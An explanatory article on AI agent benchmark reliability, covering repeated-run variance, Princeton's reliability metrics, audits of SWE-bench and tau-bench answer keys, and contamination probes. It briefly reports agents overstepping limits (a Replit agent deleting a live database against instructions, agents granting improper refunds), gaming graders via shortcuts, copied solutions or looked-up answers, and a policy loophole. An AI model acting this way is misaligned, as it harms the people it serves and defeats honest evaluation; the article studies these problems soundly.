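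This example shows how a difference can grow, but not how often it changes the result. Nearly all pairs of runs diverged early, yet Devstral-2 would get the same result in all five attempts on 73% of tasks, so many of the differences must be harmless. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because a small difference has more steps in which to grow. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and a longer task also gives an agent more chances to notice a mistake. Their scaffolds also kept the full history of each run, whereas many commercial agents shorten or summarise it, which could add variation.

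### Fifteen models under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeated tasks and then changed the conditions one at a time. The final version of their paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted GAIA's 165 public questions and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks without known faults. According to the paper, each agent made five attempts at each task, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

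- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On tau-bench, the simulated customer kept up the new style throughout the conversation.
- **Tool faults.** A program interfered with 20% of tool calls by simulating timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost or damaged data.
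- **Formats.** A departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", for example, and a field called flight_number became flightNumber.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. They turned all this into scores between 0 and 1 for the four dimensions of reliability.

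| Dimension | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average of three scores: same result, similar actions, similar cost | See below |
| Robustness | Pass rate under each change divided by the normal pass rate, capped at 1, then averaged | A fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 90% confidence loses 0.01 if the agent is right and 0.81 if it is wrong |
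| Safety | 1 minus the share of trials with a broken rule times the average severity | Breaches in 10% of trials with severity 0.5 score 0.95 |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### Outcome consistency and its correction

Outcome consistency, the part of the consistency score that concerns passes and failures, is the (2p − 1)² measure that distinguishes a steady agent from an erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this calculation after their first version appeared. The two versions give these scores for five attempts.

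| Attempts passed | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The original calculation divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that pass rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But it used the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which makes the variance a quarter larger when there are five attempts. So every task with mixed results scored −0.25, which the code replaced with 0. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard.

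Each faulty score was the share of tasks on which an agent got the same result every time, because a task scored 1 if all its attempts agreed and 0 otherwise. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for tau-bench listed scores from 0.31 to 0.77 for 13 agents. These correspond to between 8 and 20 of the 26 tasks, so even the most consistent agent got mixed results on six.

The corrected scores are somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of passing every task ought to score 0, but five attempts can't split evenly between passes and failures, and it would score 0.2 on average. With three attempts it would score 0.33. Princeton uses the formula because it describes the attempts the researchers observed and does not estimate what further attempts would show. That is a fair aim, but it means that outcome consistency scores from different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

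The correction did not change the general conclusion. The team's announcement of the first version, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, described the gains in reliability across 14 models as modest. The final paper, which uses the new formula and includes newer models, describes them as small.

### Results by dimension

The scores below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

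| Model | Released | GAIA: passed | GAIA: reliability | tau-bench: passed | tau-bench: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate on GAIA rose by 24 points and reliability rose by 0.04. Across the 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The researchers suggest that tau-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent many more ways to fail.

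Consistency improved little. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's consistency score was 0.81 for the mix of actions and 0.61 for their order. The amount of computing an agent used also varied, especially on harder questions, which makes costs hard to budget. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

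Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and changed formats, but rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 for robustness to rewording, losing nearly a third of its correct answers when the questions were written more casually. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. Most recent models handled rewording well on tau-bench, where even a clumsy request leads to one of a few possible actions. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent to the wrong websites, and each later step builds on the mistake.

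The test of tool faults exposes agents to few errors. In the published code, the program that interferes with a call also retries it up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of all calls reach the agent as errors. In a trial with ten calls, the agent has roughly a one in five chance of seeing any error. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle an unreliable system. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what happens in use.

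Results on predictability were mixed. Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual pass rate, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination is the chance that an agent gives higher confidence to a task it passed than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so the newer model's confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Someone who wants to save time by checking only the doubtful answers needs good discrimination, even when calibration is high.

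The clearest improvement was in safety. In Princeton's tau-bench runs, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke a rule in 64% of its trials (*Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and GPT-5.5 did so in 6% (*GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach, and severe breaches were rare. These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model that can misread a log, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

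### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The paper's main claim is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Reliability lags partly because an agent that fails the same task on every run gets full marks for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents answered 12.9% of questions correctly and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84.

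The tau-bench scores appear to come from three attempts at each task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 passes in 78 trials, but no whole number of passes in 130 trials gives that percentage. With three attempts, a task's outcome consistency is 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they do not. GPT-5.5's overall outcome consistency of 0.829 therefore means that 21 of the 26 tasks had the same result every time and five had mixed results, since (21 + 5/9)/26 = 0.829. The five mixed tasks account for between 5 and 10 of the 62 passes, so the agent must have passed 18 or 19 tasks on every attempt.

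The same calculation works for Claude 3 Haiku and for GPT-5.2, whose scores are in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Trials passed | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

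Reliability has lagged in the sense that the number of tasks that depend on luck fell only from seven to five, a change small enough to be chance. But Claude 3 Haiku was mostly consistent because it repeatedly failed the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 mostly passed the same tasks each time. Outcome consistency doesn't measure this difference, which would matter a great deal to an airline. Three passes in a row are weak evidence about any single task, but the number of tasks passed three times in a row rose from at most three to at least 18, an increase far too large to be chance.

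The comparison between reliability and pass rates also depends on their scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and it had little room to rise because every agent scored at least 0.84 on it, averaged over the two benchmarks. One way to allow for this is to compare how far each measure is from perfect. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half as many trials as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its distance from perfect reliability shrank by less than a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.18. On tau-bench, its failures fell by 37% and its distance from perfect reliability by about a quarter. Reliability still improved less than the pass rate on both benchmarks, but on tau-bench the gap is much smaller than in the raw scores.

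The scoring also makes reliability appear to improve more than it has, because the predictability score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its pass rate, since the squared gap between its confidence and the result is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. If its pass rate rose from 50% to 80%, its overall reliability would rise by 0.10 even if it had become no better at predicting when it would fail.

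### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately, despite the objection that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with a 100% pass rate is perfectly consistent, but today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and developers keep building harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two agents with the same pass rate can still differ as much as the steady agent and the erratic one.

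This reply is convincing for GAIA-like research and for tau3-bench's banking tasks, which the best agents fail about half the time. It is less convincing for tests that agents have almost solved, because an agent with so few failures must pass most tasks every time. Even on those tests, a high pass rate doesn't show that an agent is robust, because the agent might fail if the benchmark's wording or formats changed.

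The paper also considers the objection that reliability is not always desirable. Someone who uses an agent for brainstorming wants different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may recover better from an obstacle. The paper's answer is that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out.

The choice of weights can matter more than the overall score. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar overall scores (0.79 and 0.78), but GPT-5.5 scores higher on predictability (0.80 vs. 0.71) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher on consistency (0.72 vs. 0.61). A researcher who checks only doubtful answers would give more weight to predictability, while a company that has to audit how its agent works would give more to consistency.

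Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot project, with higher minimums if nobody will review its work. To show how this could help, they match their metrics to well-known failures, including a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that a test of error severity would have exposed the danger. Their guess is reasonable but made with hindsight, and nobody has yet shown that agents with better scores on these metrics cause fewer incidents.

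The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, although switching scaffolds can change a GAIA score by tens of points. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which many programmers use. They also warn that agents may look more reliable at temperature 0 than at the higher temperatures some need to perform best. The SWE-bench experiment somewhat eases this concern, since temperature 0 did not make its three models' scores any steadier.

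### Scaffold faults and hosting

The software and services around a model can change results too. Princeton's researchers audited the scaffold they used for GAIA and found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every question with an Excel spreadsheet attached. A fault like this lowers the pass rate and raises consistency, because the agent fails those questions every time. The researchers fixed it and also blocked several ways the agent could get the answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 scores for this scaffold predate these changes, so they are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

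Several companies may host the same open model on different hardware and software. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to these hosts, compares them using tau2-bench's airline tasks. It keeps the policy, the simulated customer, the step limit and the grading the same, and reports a standard deviation with the scores. It also uses these measurements to choose which host receives requests that involve tools. A customer who uses a host directly may not get the performance that the model's developer measured on its own servers.

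### Repeated runs on newer models

This kind of evidence takes time to collect, and models change quickly. In late November 2026, the newest model on Princeton's tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. The tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model.

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, an article from a company that sells AI data and testing, reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same tasks with the same visible settings. It scored lower on the ordinary pass rate, on repeated success and on a check for unwanted changes to the data. Toloka tested the two models at different times, so a hidden change in OpenAI's service could have contributed, and some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Still, a company has reason to repeat its own tests before upgrading its agent to a newer model.

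Some developers now run each task several times, but they mostly publish the average. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) says the model's SWE-bench Pro scores were averaged over five runs. Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, is an exception because it also reports how often a model succeeded on all five attempts.

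## Audits of tasks, answer keys and graders

When an agent fails a task on every run, the agent may be unable to do it, the task may be impossible, or the grader may be rejecting correct work. Repeated runs can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to examine the task itself.

To find false fails, auditors start with tasks that strong agents keep failing. They read the instructions, the answer key and the agents' attempts, and ask whether a correct result could have passed. To find false passes, they recheck results that the grader accepted, using stricter checks such as extra software tests. They can also run an agent that makes no attempt at the tasks and see how many it passes. Most audits look for only one kind of error, so two audits of the same benchmark can report very different error rates and both be right.

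### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026. It had run its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required code details that the issue did not mention. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not ask for. The remaining seven had other faults.

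One task with overly specific tests, pylint-4551, is based on a user's request to add type hints to the diagrams a tool draws of the classes in a Python program. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the reference fix added but the issue doesn't mention. If an agent writes the same function under another name, the import fails and the agent fails the task, even if its diagrams are correct. The SWE-bench team had tried to remove tasks like this, and OpenAI's reviewers had looked for unfair tests in 2024, but both missed this one.

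The description of the task sympy-18199 covers only one of the three issues that its tests check. SymPy's function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The original pull request added this solution and also resolved two other issues with the function. OpenAI's models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

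By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, passing 480 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the 82 faulty ones, so it must have passed at least 62 of the faulty ones. If agents could never pass the faulty tasks without extra information, the highest possible score without it would be 418, or about 84%. The best score when the audit appeared was 80.9%, so agents seemed close to that limit at the time.

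An agent could still score above 84%. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and an agent could pass some of the difficult ones with a good guess. It might infer the name get_annotation from the project's naming habits, or reproduce the human fix from its training data.

### Why estimates of false fails differ

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of them faulty. If the same share of all 85 were faulty, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 6%. If that share also held for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, it would be 10%.

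METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an even lower figure. METR asked maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of the 27 tasks.

| Audit | What the reviewers examined | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 tasks that five leading agents all failed | 14 tasks (35%) |
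| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 tasks (59%) |
| METR, March 2026 | Failed changes to 27 tasks | 1 task (4%) |

The first two audits differ partly because they treated different numbers of tasks as suspect. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, that would be 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest of the difference comes from OpenAI's reviewers finding faults more often. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, and they rejected one task because the issue mentioned negative hours but the tests also checked negative minutes. But OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task and checked it again if any one of them reported a fault, so its reviewers were more likely to notice one.

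METR's reviewers counted an error only if an agent had written an acceptable change and the tests rejected it, so their figure leaves out tasks with unfair tests where the agent's change was wrong anyway. METR's agents, from 2024 and 2025, made plenty of mistakes. The sample is also small, and with one error in 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

False fails also matter more as agents improve. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the 82 faulty tasks could explain at most a quarter of its failures. For an agent that scores 80.9% and fails about 95 tasks, they could explain up to 86%. An unfair test can therefore determine which of two strong agents scores higher, even if it hardly affected comparisons between weaker agents.

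### Stricter tests for accepted changes

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original contributor edited, so an agent can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing changes by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's test files on them. They repeated any suspicious test 20 times on the reference fix to check that the test was reliable, and they ignored failures that concerned only coding style, such as stray spaces.

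Of the 877 changes, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the reference fix did not. Counting these as failures lowered the top score, CodeStory's, from 62.2% to 57.0% and the other two agents' scores by 4.6 and 3.8 points.

A project's own tests also miss some mistakes, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write new tests that reveal differences in behavior between an agent's change and the reference fix. It found such differences for 29.6% of the changes that had passed.

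One of them, for the task sympy-22714, concerns an error message about imaginary coordinates that appeared when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. CodeStory's change removed the message by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, while the reference fix repaired the check. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point that does have an imaginary coordinate. The reference fix correctly refuses to create it, but CodeStory's change allows it.

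A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, because an issue may not say what should happen in every case. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing changes by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not settle the other 51. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing changes were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by just over six points. Since they counted none of the 51 unsettled ones as wrong, the true figure may well be higher.

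*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to write extra tests, and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. Of 584 code changes that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong. In one task, the agent had to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn handle missing values. The original test removed values from both the x and y data. An IBM agent passed it with code that deleted missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths, so the code failed when only the x data had missing values.

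Yu and colleagues also found a bug in the program that reads the test results. Some Django tests print their name on one line and their result on the next, and the program mistook the text beside the result for the name. In one task, it recorded "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test. Correcting the program changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. The corrected program and the new tests together exposed 169 incorrect code changes that had counted as passes.

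These corrections changed the rank of 11 leaderboard entries, or 24.4%, which implies a total of about 45. The 169 wrong changes therefore average about four per entry, or less than one percentage point. A small correction can reorder a leaderboard when scores are close together, so the shifts in rank make the errors look larger than they are.

Stricter tests can also fail correct fixes. Brand and Denain note that a task may be impossible if only the reference fix can pass its tests. Of the four changes that Wang and colleagues judged correct, two had failed invalid new tests, and the other two differed from the reference fix only because the reference fix included unrelated edits. Both groups therefore had people check the results.

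The agents in these studies scored around 60% or less, and the rate of false passes may be different for 2026 agents. For an agent scoring 60%, false passes would add about six points, while faulty tasks could subtract as many as 16. Its true success rate could therefore be higher than its score, even though some of its accepted work is wrong.

### SWE-bench Pro and the score above 70%

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date of the withdrawal as July 8, 2026.

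The audit started with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and past attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, because what looks like a missing requirement may be obvious from how the rest of the project works. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers assessed each task and formed an opinion before they saw the analysis from the first review. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

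OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same week, and its previous one, GPT-5.5, trailed Claude Fable 5 by more than 20 points on SWE-bench Pro. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

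A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can still pass some broken tasks. OpenAI's definition of a broken task includes those whose tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete change can pass. It also includes tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which make a task harder but not always impossible.

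A score of 80.3% means the agent passed 587 tasks. The table shows the minimum number of these that were broken, assuming the agent passed every task that wasn't broken.

| | Pipeline | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with weak tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |

Weak tests can't explain all of these passes. The agent must have passed at least 26 tasks whose main fault was something else by the pipeline's count, and at least 36 by the engineers' count. It may have guessed what the tests wanted or known the original solution, or the reviewer may have judged the task too harshly. In September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 657 tasks (89.9%). These must have included at least 126 of the 200 tasks the pipeline counted as broken, and at least 175 of the 249 the engineers did.

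Scores between 70% and 90% are therefore hard to interpret. An agent could improve its score in that range by writing better software or by anticipating the tests better. Comparing agents only on tasks that passed both reviews would help distinguish these causes, but the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag have had no such review.

### An agent that does nothing

Some of tau-bench's customers ask for things that the company's policy forbids, such as changes to a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

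The GPT-4o agent in the original paper passed 35% of the airline tasks, slightly less than the 38% (19 of 50) that an agent would pass by doing nothing. Later agents scored higher on the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, where o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both reached 56% and o3 reached 54%. A score of 56% is 28 tasks, only nine more than an agent that does nothing.

A real agent still deserves credit for a correct refusal, since it has to find the right rule and keep to it while the customer argues. But the grader can't distinguish a correct refusal from a crash, or from an agent too cautious to help anybody. The problem is much smaller in retail, where GPT-4o scored 61.2% and an agent that did nothing could score 6%.

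The grader's search for required facts has a similar weakness. Because the database contains the required text, an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by sending the customer the entire database, which a real company would regard as a serious data breach.

### Correcting tau-bench's answer keys

In *SABER*, an Amazon project, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every airline and retail task in tau-bench against the written policy that agents must follow. In one retail task, the answer key exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy allows exchanges only for a different version. In one airline task, the key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the agent first changes or cancels the reservation, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both tasks.

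Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions were missing details. For example, an instruction might tell the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has two cards on file and the answer key accepts only one.

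They corrected the answer keys, added the missing details and tested three models on both versions of the benchmark. Each score is the average of three runs, with Claude Sonnet 4 simulating the user.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
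| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest airline score on the original version and the highest on the corrected one. The original answer key may have marked GPT-5 down the most because GPT-5 followed the policy even where the key did not. The corrections also made the customers' requests clearer, so some of the improvement may come from easier conversations.

Princeton's researchers removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their *τ-bench (airline, original)* page covers all 50 tasks, including the 24 with known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26. The best pass rate is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean one. The average for the 13 agents on each page rises from 44% to 62%.

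If both pages cover the same trials, these averages imply that the agents still passed about 25% of their attempts at the faulty tasks. They also failed 38% of their attempts at the clean tasks, so many of their failures had causes other than bad answer keys. The gap between the best and worst agents grew from 38 points to 51, so the clean set distinguishes stronger agents from weaker ones more clearly. With only 26 tasks, though, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 7 points.

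### Reading the logs

A pass or fail doesn't show why an agent got its result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also read the agent's logs, which record what it saw, did and wrote. They read logs from 13 agents on tau-bench's airline tasks and found many of the same faults as Cuadron and colleagues, whose earlier audit they didn't yet know about.

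They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. A stronger agent should rarely do worse on a sound task, so the second pattern suggests that good work is failing because of the answer key. They then gave two language models the policy, the log and the answer key for failed attempts, and asked whether the agent's work should have passed. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

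An audit found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine answer keys contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of the last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Without the faulty tasks, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two audits agree on most tasks. By Kirgis and colleagues' count, the Amazon audit flagged 24 tasks. Both audits flagged 20 of those and cleared 21 others, but they disagreed on nine. Reviewers can reasonably differ over whether an instruction is ambiguous, so which tasks count as "clean" depends partly on who reviews them.

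The language models helped narrow the search but also flagged many tasks that the human reviewers considered sound. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, including 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 sound ones.

Reading the logs can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in a corrected score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter to a company whose customers often ask for exceptions.

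Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark doesn't remove the need to read agents' logs, because its designers can't foresee everything an agent will do. Tau-bench is evidence for this, since half of its airline tasks were faulty even after its makers had refined them through trial conversations. If language models read the logs, a person has to check their readings, but checking 50 tasks by hand takes little work compared with building a new benchmark.

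### When the answer key and the policy disagree about a loophole

The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in tau2-bench is harder to classify than a wrong refund. Under the airline's policy, passengers can't modify a basic economy flight, but they can change their cabin class, and passengers in higher classes can change their flights. A customer could therefore upgrade first and then change the flight.

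The grader scored a refusal as the correct response. According to passages from Anthropic's safety document quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, the model did this without being told to look for loopholes, and it lowered the model's score. The model stopped when Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every way of making a modification.

This is a false fail under the policy's wording, since the agent broke no rule and the customer got the new flight. Cuadron and colleagues also treat upgrading to economy as a legitimate way to change a basic economy ticket. But an airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets may not want its agent to show customers a way around the restriction. The airline has to settle this in its policy before a grader can mark either response as correct. Anthropic's experiment suggests that companies should test whether their written rules match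 what they intended before they blame the agent.

### Answers that go out of date

Because GAIA uses the live web, its answer keys can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues recommend that test makers freeze everything the agent will use. In OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, they found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

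A Hugging Face user judged 27 of the public GAIA questions (16%) defective. OpenAI judged about the same share of SWE-bench Verified defective (82 tasks). The user's review is weaker evidence because at least six engineers reviewed each task in OpenAI's audit.

The top-scoring agent on GAIA's hidden questions, from CustomGPT.ai, matched 281 of the 301 official answers, so at most 20 of those questions can have an official answer that no agent could produce. Some of the other 281 answers may also be out of date, but an agent could still match them by finding an old copy of the web page or by having seen the answer in training.

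## Evidence of memorised answers and shortcuts

Even when a task and its grader are sound, an agent can pass without having the skill the test measures. This can happen in four ways.

1. The model trained on the task. Its training data included the issue, the reference fix or the answer key.
2. The model trained on the project's later history. It may never have seen the benchmark, but it has read release notes or newer code that reveal what the fix was.
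3. The agent looks up the answer during the test, on a website or in files that the test's makers left within reach.
4. The agent satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that handles only the cases it expects the tests to check.

Tasks newer than the model protect against memorisation, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can still look up the answers.

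### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests use a new setting called edit_only, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an edit_only setting "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes, as a programmer could, without seeing the benchmark.

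For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could reword its requests, change the other model's instructions or write the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task information the reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

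All three models reproduced details of some tasks. The most convincing published example is Gemini's. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of the Django task about usernames that end with a line break, and Gemini described the fault and wrote out both changed lines with the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a fragment of the description, in which Django shouldn't query its database "when username is None". It named the right file and function and wrote the new condition, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the fragment. But it put the condition too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under another name, such as "email". Its version could therefore reject valid logins on a site that identifies people by email address, although OpenAI calls it the exact fix.

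Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. The reference fix deletes those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix, and any agent working on the task could read them. The quotation shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but it is weak evidence that the model knew the solution.

Recalling a fix proves that a model has seen it before, but not how much this raises the model's score, since the model might have been able to write the fix anyway. GPT-5 also had 15 turns to draw out a memory, whereas an agent attempting a task gets only the issue. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.2 may have passed some of them by guessing correctly, and memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks.

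OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### How many points exposure adds

Researchers estimate the effect of memorisation by comparing an agent's results on material it has probably seen with its results on similar material it has not seen. It is hard to keep everything else the same between the two sets.

One way to test for memorisation is to disguise familiar code. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (November 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, could find the faulty file in 300 SWE-bench tasks. It succeeded on 62% of them with the real file paths and 42% with invented ones. But real paths also help a model that has never seen the project, since a login fault is probably in a folder called "auth". The 20-point drop therefore reflects the loss of both memorised information and ordinary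 clues.

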